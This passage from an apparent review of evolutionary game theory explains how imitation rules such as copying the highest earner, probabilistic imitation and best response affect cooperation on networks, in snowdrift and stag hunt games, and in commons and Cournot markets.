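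Players who use best response don't copy anyone. Since defecting always earns a player more in a Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone who revises chooses to defect, whatever the network or the order of revisions. Unlike a copier, a best responder can choose an action that none of its neighbours use, but in this game it never has a reason to reintroduce cooperation. Consistent with this, simulations in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors ended with practically the same level of cooperation on grids, random networks and networks with a few very well-connected players.

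### Copying the best compared with looser copying

*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) compared copy-the-best with four imitation rules that involve chance. One was probabilistic imitation as defined above, and another let a player consider all its neighbours instead of one. Under the other two, players occasionally copied someone who had earned less. Roca and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T and S in steps of 0.05, with T up to 2 and S down to −1. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players, on grids with four, six or eight neighbours and on random networks with the same numbers of neighbours.

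In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only copy-the-best raised cooperation substantially. Under the other rules, fixed neighbours made almost no difference across the range of payoffs, and defectors usually took over. This contradicts Hauert's 2002 study, which concluded that the benefit of fixed neighbours hardly depended on the rule. Roca and colleagues blame the length of Hauert's runs, which lasted 48 rounds, whereas rules that involve chance need well over 1,000 on a grid of that size.

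The explanation again lies at the border. With z = 8, a straight border advances into the defectors' territory under copy-the-best if 5 + 3S exceeds 3T, or

T − S < 5/3.

When players update at the same time, every defector along the border makes the same comparison, so the whole row switches and the border stays straight. Under looser copying, only some switch, which leaves a ragged border where some defectors have extra cooperators to exploit. The border also advances because a player's neighbours on this grid are often neighbours of each other, so a defector who switches joins several cooperators, not just the one it copied. On the grid with z = 4, where no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, the results were close to those on a random network.

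Among the rules compared here for pursuing a higher payoff, copying the best most often sustains cooperation, which counts against Pereira and Martinez's claim that greed for the highest payoff ruins everyone. They compare copying with the aspiration rule, which can escape from universal defection if players switch together. Best responders defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they never look at who earned the most. Probabilistic imitators, who settle for any improvement, nearly always end up defecting too. Copying the best can protect cooperation because, as on the ring, players mistake the payoff of a good position for the payoff of cooperating.

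That defence is limited, because the condition T − S < 5/3 covers only two-ninths of the Prisoner's Dilemmas in the range that Roca and colleagues studied. In most of the others, copying the best doesn't restore cooperation either. When everyone is everyone's neighbour, copying the best ends cooperation in a single revision, faster than any looser rule.

Roca and colleagues also repeated their simulations with players updating one at a time. For copy-the-best, the results differed clearly only when T was above 5/3 and S was below about 0.3, mostly in games where S is slightly higher than P. They place Huberman and Glance's game in this region. Outside this region, the border can usually advance one player at a time, because when one player switches, its neighbours follow.

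### When copying errors help

Copying the best requires players to compare all their neighbours without error. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, relaxed this requirement by letting each player use probabilistic imitation with probability ρ and copy the best otherwise. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, either rule alone led to full defection, but nearly everyone cooperated over a wide range of mixtures.

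A straight border doesn't move in this game under copy-the-best alone, because T − S is 1.8. Occasional probabilistic imitation gets it moving in three steps:

1. A border cooperator, who earns 2.9, happens to copy a defector who earned 3.3. This leaves a gap in the border.
2. Two of the defectors facing the gap now have only two cooperating neighbours and earn 2.2. One of them happens to copy a cooperator who earned 2.9, and so sticks out from the border.
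3. A defector beside this new cooperator earns 4.4, but it can see a cooperator who earned 4.6. If it copies the best, it switches too, then its neighbour does the same, and the border advances by a row.

The last step works if 6 + 2S exceeds 4T, which is equivalent to 2T − S < 3. This is the same comparison that decides whether a lone switcher returns to defection when players revise one at a time, except that self-interaction adds a point to the cooperator's side. Whether an accident can start an advance therefore depends on the payoffs.

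Two chance events have to coincide, which happens with a frequency proportional to ρ², so a population that makes very few errors takes extremely long to recover. Errors can also do harm. When T is above 4/3, a defector on a ragged stretch of border can have six cooperating neighbours and earn more than 8, the most any cooperator can earn, so the players around it copy its defection.

The effect of mixing rules is less uniform if each player has its own rule. In *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2010), some players copied the best while others chose whom to copy with a probability that rose with payoff. Anyone who copied a neighbour adopted both its rule and its action. At every temptation to defect tested, cooperation was higher when everyone copied the best than when everyone used the other rule. Mixing the two kinds of players could lower cooperation,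 but on networks with a few very well-connected players, some mixtures raised it in a way that resembled the boost from copying errors. The mechanism must be different, because the rules spread along with the actions.

### Best response with a private way out

Best response always leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so studies of this rule tend to use games in which the best action depends on what the neighbours do. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026), players can cooperate, defect or solve the problem alone. Two cooperators share the cost 2c of a project worth b to each. A lone cooperator bears the full cost, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets the benefit free. Solving the problem alone has a cost c_I, which lies between c and 2c.

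| Your action | Partner cooperates | Partner does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | b − 2c |
| Defect | b | 0 |
| Solve it alone | b − c_I | b − c_I |

If everyone solves the problem alone, each earns c_I − c less per partner than if everyone cooperated. But no one has a reason to change, because a player with no cooperating neighbours earns most by acting alone. This is a tragedy of the commons in the full sense, and players reach it without copying anyone.

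Takesue simulated the game on a 100 × 100 grid with z = 4 and c = 1. One random player revised at a time and usually, though not always, chose the best response. A player with one cooperating neighbour earns 4b − 7c by cooperating, b by defecting and 4(b − c_I) by acting alone. Cooperation is therefore its best choice if

b > 7c/3 and c_I > 7c/4.

These two lines closely matched the simulated boundary between populations where everyone acted alone and those where all three actions survived. For example, at b = 2.6 and c_I = 1.5, everyone acts alone and earns 1.1 per neighbour instead of 1.6.

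For other numbers of neighbours, the conditions become b > (2z − 1)c/(z − 1) and c_I > (2z − 1)c/z.

| Neighbours z | Benefit b must exceed | Cost of acting alone must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3c | 1.5c |
| 4 | 2.33c | 1.75c |
| 8 | 2.14c | 1.88c |

With few neighbours, cooperation can withstand a cheaper private alternative but needs a larger benefit to get started. In Takesue's earlier simulations of the same game, imitation on a network widened the range of payoffs in which cooperators persisted. Under best response, a small neighbourhood often narrowed that range.

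The conditions are a rule of thumb, since they leave out how the neighbours' own choices change. They fail in well-mixed populations and, on the grid with four neighbours, when b exceeds 3c. In that second case, cooperation can survive even if acting alone costs less than 1.75c. Defecting is not always the best reply in this game, so it is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the results do not show what best response can do in one.

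### Whom to copy when groups overlap

People often belong to several groups at once, so they can choose where to look for someone to copy. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, modelled a population in which each player belongs to k groups of m members and plays a separate game in each. To revise its action, a player picks s of its groups, looks at q other members in each and copies one of these peers. It is slightly more likely to copy a more successful peer.

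Lin and colleagues derived a condition for cooperators to be more likely to take over the population than defectors. The numbers s and q affect it only through what they call information diversity, the chance that two of the consulted peers come from different groups:

D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1).

In the public goods game, r again stands for the factor that multiplies each group's pot. With six groups per player and four members per group, their formula gives these thresholds for r:

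| Groups consulted | Peers in each | Information diversity | Cooperation favoured if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 3.59 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.37 |

At r = 4, a contributor gets back everything it puts in, so there is no dilemma. Players who consult only one group therefore never favour cooperation while contributing still lowers their own payoff. Asking more people in the same group doesn't help, and it hinders cooperation when players consult two groups. Asking two peers from two different groups is enough to reach the lowest threshold.

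This is probably because members of a group share the same pot, so a defector has an advantage over the contributors. Comparing groups also reveals the higher payoffs in those with many contributors. Players who include their own payoff in the comparison reduce the diversity and raise the threshold, because they belong to every group they consult.

*When groups attract* separates the success of groups from the success of individuals. Players choose a group and then a member of it to copy, and success can influence either choice or both. For large populations in which each player belongs to k groups of g members, with few overlaps, the approximate thresholds are:

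| What success influences | Threshold for r/g | Threshold for r if k = 2 and g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of group only | k/(k + g − 1) | 1.6 |
| Both choices | (kg + k)/(kg + k + g − 1) | 3.1 |
| The choice of individual only | 1 | 4 |

The last row agrees with Lin and colleagues' result for players who consult a single group. Copying a random member of a successful group is far better for cooperation.

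The three rules ranked in the same order on 24 networks built from real data, such as co-authorship and political collaboration. When players copied each other's rules as well as their actions, cooperators tended to adopt the rule based on group success alone. Because that rule compares groups, it amounts to copying at random if the whole population forms one group, and a mixture of the three rules then keeps the share of cooperators below one half.

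The study also surveyed six families of large language models about which rule they preferred. On average they slightly favoured the rule that uses both kinds of success, although copying by group success alone promotes cooperation more. The models only stated their preferences and did not play the game on a network.

Both studies derive their thresholds for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence whom players copy. The copy-the-best rule is the opposite extreme, so the thresholds may not apply to it. In *When groups attract*, cooperation counts as favoured once its average share exceeds one half, and under weak selection that share stays close to one half. Each contribution in this game adds r − 1 to the total payoff, so a population just above the threshold earns only about half the maximum.

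## Other games, and networks with unequal numbers of neighbours

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever its neighbours do. Two well-known games change this by each reversing the order of two payoffs. The snowdrift game puts S above P, so that T > R > S > P, and the stag hunt puts R above T, so that R > T > P > S. In both games, a player's better action depends on what the others do, so copying success can have different effects.

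### The snowdrift game

A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Clearing it is worth b to each of them and takes work that costs c, which they split if both shovel. With b = 3 and c = 2, a driver's payoffs are:

| Your action | The other driver shovels | The other driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel (cooperate) | R = b − c/2 = 2 | S = b − c = 1 |
| Stay in the car (defect) | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

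Each driver would rather the other shovelled, but would rather shovel alone than never get home. Doebeli and Hauert suggest yeast as a natural example. Some cells secrete an enzyme that releases food around them, and other cells can eat that food without making the enzyme. A cell with no enzyme-making neighbours may still do better to make the enzyme than to starve.

In a well-mixed population, each action earns more than the other when it is rare. If players drift gradually towards the action that earns more, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c). With b = 3 and c = 2, half the players cooperate and everyone earns 1.5 per partner. Everyone would earn 2 if all cooperated, so this is a tragedy of the commons in the full sense, even though cooperation survives.

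Cooper and colleagues proved that probabilistic imitation quickly brings a fully connected population to such a mixture. The mixture then lasts for a time that grows exponentially with the number of players.

Under the copy-the-best rule, everyone sees the same highest earner, so when all players update at once, they all end up with the same action. The population can end up better off if it starts with fewer cooperators. If slightly fewer than half cooperate at first, cooperators earn more and everyone becomes a cooperator. If more than half cooperate, defectors earn more, everyone defects and nobody earns anything again.

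### Snowdrift on a grid

Cooperators survive in a well-mixed snowdrift population, but Hauert and Doebeli reported in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004) that they often do worse with fixed neighbours. They used probabilistic imitation and set R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, so that a single number, r, describes how much a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting.

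On their grids, the share of cooperators exceeded the well-mixed value of 1 − r only when r was small. At moderate r the share was below 1 − r, and at high r cooperators died out, although some would have survived in a well-mixed population. Doebeli and Hauert say the result holds for different numbers of neighbours and different update rules, but in later simulations it did not hold for every update rule.

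Hauert and Doebeli's explanation concerns the shape of the clusters. On a grid with z = 8 and r = 0.6, a cooperator at a straight border earns 5 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.2 and a defector earns 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, so cooperators can advance at first. But they advance unevenly, and a defector left in a gap with six cooperating neighbours earns 6 × 1.6 = 9.6, more than any cooperator can. Its neighbours then tend to copy it, and defection spreads into the cluster.

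However, thin strands of cooperators can survive. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, while each defector beside it earns 1.6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a lone cooperator always earns less than its neighbours. In a run on EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, a broad stripe of cooperators first grows branches, and then defectors reduce it to a skeleton. Thin clusters have long borders, which give defectors many cooperators to exploit.

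Roca and colleagues doubt this explanation. Nowak and May's payoffs, with S equal to P, lie on the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. The payoffs change smoothly across that boundary, so it would be strange if clusters protected cooperators on one side and harmed them on the other.

They attribute the difference to the update rule. In their simulations with six or eight neighbours, copying the best raised cooperation in the snowdrift game too, while probabilistic imitation lowered it. This also explains why Killingback and Doebeli, who used the copy-the-best rule in 1996, found that space helped cooperators in the same kind of game. Under that rule with z = 8, cooperators advance across a straight border with defectors for any r below 5/6.

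Roca and colleagues also give a more general reason why looser copying lowers cooperation. In the snowdrift game, the two actions earn the same when a share 1 − r of a player's neighbours cooperate. If cooperators cluster even slightly, the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours tends to be higher than in the whole population. The two actions then earn the same while the overall share of cooperators is still below 1 − r.

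On a ring with z = 2, a mixture of cooperators and defectors usually can't last. Cooper and colleagues proved that under probabilistic imitation, a long ring that starts at random almost certainly ends with everyone cooperating if R + S is greater than T + P, and with everyone defecting if R + S is smaller. In the snowdrift game, cooperation therefore takes over if b is greater than 1.5c. At b = 1.4c, a well-mixed population would keep about 44% cooperators, but the ring would lose them all.

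The snowdrift game also has a version for larger groups. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) let each additional cooperator in a group add less benefit than the one before, as when hungry yeast cells gain more from the first food than from later food. On grids, fixed neighbours helped cooperation in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, though only over a limited range of costs. In games of the snowdrift type, they sometimes helped cooperation but often harmed it.

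### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, and one who hunts hares catches more if the other is not hunting them too.

| Your action | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Hunt hares (defect) | T = 3 | P = 2 |

In the stag hunt, no one gains by defecting on a cooperator, but cooperating is risky because others may not cooperate. With these payoffs, hunting stag gives a player a higher payoff than defecting only if more than two-thirds of the player's partners also hunt stag.

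In a large well-mixed population, copying success therefore spreads whichever action earns more at first. If 70% cooperate at first, everyone ends up cooperating and earning 4 per partner. If 60% do, everyone ends up defecting, and copying lowers the average payoff from about 2.5 to 2, even though players have no incentive to exploit cooperators.

On a grid with z = 8, a small cluster can be enough to prevent this. A cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns 32, the highest payoff possible, so under the copy-the-best rule none of those neighbours switches to defecting. A square of nine cooperators therefore survives in every stag hunt. Here the cooperators along its sides earn 20 and the most successful defectors outside earn 3T + 5P = 19, so the square also grows, and cooperation spreads across the whole grid.

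Simulations by Roca and colleagues support this. On grids with six or eight neighbours, copying the most successful neighbour led to almost full cooperation in the stag hunt, whether a third, half or two-thirds of players cooperated at first. Fixed neighbours also helped cooperation under looser copying rules, although the starting share of cooperators still mattered. How players copy affects the benefit of space less in the stag hunt than in the other games the team studied.

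Not every arrangement of neighbours brings that benefit. With the payoffs in the table, R + S = 4 is less than T + P = 5, so Cooper and colleagues' theorem predicts that probabilistic imitators on a long ring will end up hunting hares, even if 90% cooperate at first, which would be enough to lead a well-mixed population to full cooperation. Under the copy-the-best rule, long rows of cooperators on the same ring would survive, because their inner members earn 8 and the defectors at the border earn 5.

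### Why players copy hubs

If all players have the same number of neighbours, their payoffs differ only because of what they and their neighbours do. On many real networks, a few players, called hubs, have far more neighbours than the rest. A hub can have a high payoff simply because it plays more games.

Suppose T = 1.5, the other payoffs are Nowak and May's, and a cooperating hub has 20 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate. The hub earns 12. One of its neighbours is a defector whose own four neighbours all cooperate, so it earns 6, the most that a player with four neighbours can earn. Under the copy-the-best rule, this defector copies the hub or a neighbour who earned even more. If it copies the hub, the hub's payoff rises to 13, which makes others more likely to copy the hub too.

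A defecting hub in the same position would earn 18, and its neighbours would copy it too. But its score would fall by 1.5 points for each cooperator who did so. Once only four of its neighbours cooperated, it would earn 6 and would probably copy a cooperating hub it was linked to. Being copied therefore tends to reinforce a hub's cooperation but undermines its defection.

Players here again mistake the payoff of a position for the payoff of an action. After copying the hub, the defector with four neighbours can earn at most 4, which is at least 2 points less than before. But its four neighbours gain 1 point each if they all cooperate, so total payoff rises.

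From 2005 onwards, Santos and Pacheco simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game on scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. Players added up the payoffs from all their links and copied neighbours probabilistically. Cooperators came to dominate over much of the range of payoffs, including in games where they would have died out if everyone had the same number of links.

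The result depends heavily on players comparing their total payoffs. If they compare average payoffs per game instead, the cooperating hub in the example scores 12/20 = 0.6 and the defector beside it scores 1.5, so the defector no longer has any reason to copy the hub, and the hub may copy the defector. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2008) moved gradually from summed to averaged payoffs and found that the advantage of these networks disappeared.

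Charging players for each link has a similar effect. With a charge of h per link, the hub earns 12 − 20h and the defector earns 6 − 4h, so the defector earns more when h exceeds 0.375. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, found that even fairly small charges could remove the benefit of hubs. If everyone has the same number of links, a charge lowers all payoffs equally and doesn't change which neighbour is most successful.

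Whether hubs help cooperation in a real population therefore depends on what people or animals compare. Total income or number of offspring is closer to a summed payoff. An average payoff makes more sense if each interaction takes time that a player could have spent on another.

### Random networks

Numbers of neighbours are extremely unequal in scale-free networks. Durán and Mulet studied a milder inequality by comparing random networks in which every player had exactly z neighbours with random networks in which the number varied by chance around an average of z. They used Nowak and May's payoffs, and players copied whoever had the highest total payoff in their neighbourhood.

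On random networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, z, cooperation was highest when the temptation T was below z/(z − 1), and cooperators were always a minority when T was above 3/2. Between these values, the share of cooperators could keep fluctuating if z was at least 5. With z = 4 it always settled, although on a square grid with the same z there is a range of T in which the pattern keeps changing. Durán and Mulet could not explain the difference, but suspected that it came from the lack of spatial correlations on a random network.

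More neighbours helped whichever action was already favoured. At low T, cooperation rose with z once z was above 2, while at high T it fell. With more than about five neighbours, the final share of cooperators hardly depended on the starting share. With two neighbours it depended strongly, and Durán and Mulet calculated it exactly. If a share p of players cooperate at first, the final share is

p³(3 − 8p + 13p² − 12p³ + 7p⁴ − 2p⁵).

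This gives 72% when p is 0.9 and, as on the ring, about 14% when p is one half.

When players had unequal numbers of neighbours, with an average of six, the share of cooperators was higher at every T than when everyone had exactly six. Cooperators with many neighbours could survive at high temptations and spread cooperation to others. The clear ranges of T also disappeared. Players with different numbers of neighbours have different thresholds, so larger networks had more thresholds, and the share of cooperators changed almost smoothly with T. At high T, the share of cooperators depended strongly on the starting share, probably because much depended on whether the best-connected players happened to cooperate.

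Random links can help cooperators even without hubs. In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) gave every player four neighbours and used a noisy imitation rule, so players occasionally copied someone who had earned less. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give a neighbour a benefit b. Cooperators died out on a square grid unless b was at least about 48 times c, but on random networks they survived when c was a considerably larger fraction of b.

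Segovia-Martin found the reverse. When players copied the most successful of eight neighbours, cooperation declined sooner on random networks than on the grid. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different rules, payoffs and numbers of neighbours, but neither supports a general claim that random links are good or bad for cooperation.

### Links that respond to cooperation

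The links in all these networks are fixed, but people can also spend more time with those who cooperate. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, June 2026) analyses an extreme case in which links adjust much faster than behaviour. Each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of a link is the average of the two players' levels. A link therefore has strength 1 between two full cooperators, ½ between a full cooperator and a defector, and 0 between two defectors. Players adjust their levels towards those of the players they are linked to, and adjust faster towards those who earn more.

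Suppose a share w of a large population cooperates fully at first and the rest defect. Scaled by the size of the population, a cooperator earns bw − c(1 + w)/2 and a defector earns bw/2. Cooperators therefore earn more if

w > c/(b − c).

A quarter of the population is enough when b = 5c, but half is needed when b = 3c. On a network with fixed, equal links, everyone receives the same benefit, so cooperators always earn less than defectors.

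The two groups then move towards each other until everyone has the same level of cooperation. Russell and colleagues proved that the average level never falls along the way if b is at least 3c and w lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). If w is strictly inside these limits, the final level approaches full cooperation as payoffs more strongly influence whom players imitate. Total payoff rises faster than cooperation in this model, because more cooperative players both give more and have stronger links. When everyone has level x, each player earns (b − c)x² per partner.

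As with hubs, cooperators succeed because payoffs are summed. Defectors interact only with cooperators, so they receive b per unit of interaction and lose nothing. Cooperators receive less than b per unit and also lose c. If players compared average payoffs instead, defectors would always look more successful, and the advantage of having stronger links would disappear.

### When more cooperation lowers total payoff

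In the snowdrift game, clearing the road is worth 2b to the pair and costs c in total, whether one driver does the work or both do. A cooperator and a defector therefore earn as much between them as two cooperators (T + S = 2R). On a grid with z = 4, a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors would earn the same total as full cooperation.

If two people who shovel together get in each other's way, T + S can exceed 2R. Take T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0. In a large well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the average payoff per partner is

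3x² + 7x(1 − x) = 7x − 4x².

The average payoff is highest when seven-eighths of the players cooperate, at about 3.06, and falls to 3 when everyone does. Gradual copying stops when half the players cooperate, with an average payoff of 2.5. In a well-mixed snowdrift game, it always stops below the level of cooperation that gives the highest average payoff, because S is less than T. More cooperation would therefore raise this population's average payoff, but only until seven-eighths of the players cooperate.

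The difference is larger on the grid with z = 4. In the chessboard pattern, each cooperator earns 8 and each defector earns 20, an average of 14. If everyone cooperated, each player would earn 12. Halving the number of cooperators in this pattern raises the total payoff by a sixth, although the remaining cooperators are worse off.

Copying the highest earner would destroy this arrangement in one round. Each cooperator has four defecting neighbours who earned 20, so all the cooperators would defect and everyone would earn nothing from then on. Best responders would keep the arrangement, because a cooperator would earn 0 instead of 8 by defecting, and a defector would earn 12 instead of 20 by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, best response always leads to defection, so the ranking of the two rules can reverse between games.

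Promoting cooperation can also lower a population's total payoff. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc compare players who punish defectors with players who reward cooperators, in well-mixed populations of 50 playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The punisher or rewarder gives up 1 point to lower or raise the other player's payoff by an amount that varies.

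Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but rewards usually produced a higher total payoff. Making each punishment take more points from its target, while the punisher gave up the same number, tended to reduce the total. If a punisher gives up 1 point to take 3 from a defector, the pair loses 4 points. If a player gives up 1 point to reward another with 3, the pair gains 2.

The model partly builds in the advantage of rewards, because two rewarders who each give up 1 point to give the other 3 both gain a net 2 points, even if the reward doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Rewards would have less of an advantage if they only moved payoff from one player to another.

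In later work, total payoff is the objective from the start. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) studies how much an institution should spend on incentives in a well-mixed population, and whether the amount that is best for welfare differs from the least it can spend to secure cooperation. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* also considers players with fixed neighbours, where an institution can decide whom to reward based on each neighbourhood instead of the whole population.

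## Copying the highest earner when all draw on one resource

On a grid or network, a player's choice affects only its neighbours' payoffs. But when people fish the same lake, each person's catch leaves less for everyone, as in Hardin's pasture. If they all copy whoever earned most, they can end up with nothing. They would do better if each person worked out what was best for themselves.

### A commons with ten users

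Suppose N users share a resource. User i takes an amount x_i, and X is the total that they all take. Ali (2002), in *Cooperative behavior in a spatial model of "commons"*, gives each user a payoff of

x_i(2 − X/N).

The return on each unit taken is 2 − X/N, where X is the total taken and N is the number of users. It falls as users take more, and reaches zero when they take 2 each, because by then they have destroyed the resource. Total payoff is X(2 − X/N), which is highest when X = N, so the group does best when everyone takes 1 and earns 1.

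Suppose that one of ten users takes 2 while the others still take 1. The return drops from 1 to 0.9, so the greedy user earns 1.8 and the others earn 0.9. If everyone sees everyone's payoff, the other nine all copy the greedy user. The total taken rises to 20, the return drops to zero and nobody earns anything.

| Users who take 2 | Each of them earns | Each user who takes 1 earns | Total payoff |
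|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

The group loses only 0.1 points when the first user turns greedy, and the other 9.9 when the rest copy. Since everyone gets the same return per unit, a user who takes 2 units earns twice as much as one who takes 1, however little the resource yields.

A single user can't lead the group back to restraint either. If one user goes back to taking 1 while the other nine take 2, it earns 0.1 and they each earn 0.2, so it copies them and everyone earns zero again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator who copies a defector at least switches to the action that gives it a higher payoff. Here the user gives up an action that had raised its payoff and was the best it could do against nine users who each took 2.

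### Why selfish users do better than copiers

If the others take Y in total, a self-interested user's best response is to take N − Y/2. When everyone chooses this way, each takes 2N/(N + 1) at equilibrium and earns 4N/(N + 1)². Ten users each take about 1.82 and earn 0.33. This is still a tragedy of the commons, since each could have earned 1, but it is better than the zero that copying leads to. The advantage over copying is larger in small groups. Two users earn 0.89 each, while a hundred earn only 0.04 each.

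Selfish users do better than copiers because they respond to their own payoff, whereas copiers respond to how their payoff compares with others'. A user who takes more gains the return on the extra units but lowers the return on the units it was already taking. A selfish user stops taking more when the loss outweighs the gain. But the lower return affects everyone, so as long as it is above zero, whoever takes the most still earns the most, and copiers imitate that user.

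At the selfish equilibrium, each of the ten users earns 0.331. If one of them increases what it takes from 1.82 to 2, its payoff drops to 0.327, but the others' payoffs drop further, to 0.298 each. Under the copy-the-best rule, the others then imitate this user because it earns the most, even though taking more lowered its own payoff.

Biologists call behaviour "spite" when it harms the individual but harms others more. Copiers can behave this way without wanting to hurt anyone. *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets* (Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, 2003) traces the evolutionary argument to William Hamilton, who showed in 1970 how spite could help a species survive.

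### Vega-Redondo's theorem

The same problem arises in a Cournot oligopoly, a market in which a few firms sell the same product and the price falls as their combined output rises. A firm's output corresponds to what a user takes from the commons, and the price minus the cost of production corresponds to the return per unit.

In the Nash equilibrium of this market, each firm allows for the effect of its own output on the price. In the competitive outcome, also called Walrasian, each firm acts as if its output did not affect the price, and expands until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. Total output is higher and profits are lower than in the Nash equilibrium. In the commons, the competitive outcome is for everyone to take 2.

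Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that identical firms reach the competitive outcome if they copy whichever firm made the most profit, even when there are few firms. In each round, every firm has some chance of revising its output. A firm that revises usually copies the most profitable output from the previous round, but occasionally picks one at random. As these random choices become rarer, the share of time in which all firms produce the competitive output approaches 100%.

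Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, gives a short proof of a more general result. Applied to firms, it has three steps:

1. Without random choices, all firms eventually produce the same amount, because there is always some chance that they all copy the same firm in the same round. After that they have nothing different to copy.
2. If some firms produce the competitive output and the rest all produce some other amount, the firms at the competitive output earn more. When the rest produce less, the price is above its competitive level, which favours the larger output. When the rest produce more, the price is below that level, which favours the smaller output. In both cases the favoured output is the competitive one.
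3. One random choice of the competitive output is therefore enough to draw all the other firms to it. But a single firm that leaves the competitive output earns less than the rest, so nobody follows it.

The firms thus need more than one random choice to leave the competitive outcome but only one to reach it, so they spend nearly all their time there when random choices are very rare. Schipper adds that they get there fairly quickly, because one suitable random choice is enough. In the commons, leaving is even harder if users can take only 1 or 2. All ten would have to switch to 1 in the same round, because anyone who still took 2 would earn the most and the others would copy that user.

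The outcome is bad for the firms but good for their customers, who pay less. Most shared resources have no such customers, so gains to others offset less of the users' loss.

Schipper's version covers games in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and a total of everyone's actions. It also requires that a player who prefers a larger action to a smaller one at some total still prefers it at any lower total. This fits a commons, where taking more is most attractive when others take little.

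One of Schipper's examples is a resource in which users can invest time or money that would earn c per unit elsewhere. A unit invested in the resource earns α − βX, where α and β are positive constants and X is now the total investment. Copying leads users to invest until α − βX = c, so they earn no more than they would if the resource didn't exist. Their total investment is then twice the amount that would give them the highest total payoff.

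*The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) describes players in such games as behaving as if each were too small to affect the total. When ten people use a lake, each of them does affect the total, but if they copy the highest earner, they end up acting as if they had no effect on it.

### A small advantage for one firm

The theorem assumes that all firms have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2007, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2010) that it fails if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs than the others. With this cost difference, if firms can adjust output in small enough steps, every outcome in which they all produce the same amount recurs in the long run, from the most profitable to the least.

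This can happen in the commons. Suppose all ten users take 2, and one has an extra income of 0.2 per round that the others wrongly attribute to how much it takes. If this user returns to taking 1, it earns 0.1 from the resource and 0.3 in total, while the others earn 0.2. The others copy it, so everyone takes 1 again. This restraint may not last, because an ordinary user who then takes 2 earns 1.8, more than the lucky user's 1.1, and everyone copies that user.

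Apesteguia and colleagues simulated groups of three firms for 60 rounds, with random choices 10% or 20% of the time. One firm received a small bonus in each round. Excluding the bonus, profits were more than 35% higher than when the firms were identical.

People in the same situation behaved differently. Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play in groups of three. The students didn't know how the game worked, but after each round they saw what everyone in their group had chosen and earned. Total profit was highest when each player produced 20 and fell to zero when each produced 40, the competitive output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produced 30 and earned 900 points per round. In some groups, one player also received a bonus of 50 points per round.

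Average output was 34.1 without the bonus and 34.7 with it, and profits were about 40% below the Nash level in both cases. The most common choice was 40. Inequality between users therefore doesn't seem to reliably protect against this kind of tragedy, even though the theorem doesn't hold when users are unequal. The experiment was short, but the simulations had predicted a large effect within the same number of rounds.

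### Firms that can change their rule

In all these models, firms never stop copying, even if it ruins them. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) let firms choose between copying the most profitable firm and playing a best response. Each firm tracks its average profit since it last changed rule. When it reconsiders, it can adopt only a rule that some firm already uses, and it has some chance of adopting the rule of the firm with the highest average. Firms occasionally choose a rule or an output by mistake.

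Ding and colleagues proved that all firms end up using the same rule. If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about output, the firms may in the long run either all use best response and produce the Nash output or all copy and produce the competitive output.

Best response surprisingly survives even though copiers earn more than best responders in the same market. In an example from the paper, four firms face a price of 90 minus total output, and a firm that produces q has a cost of q²/2. Each firm produces 18 and earns 162 in the competitive outcome, and produces 15 and earns 337.5 in the Nash equilibrium.

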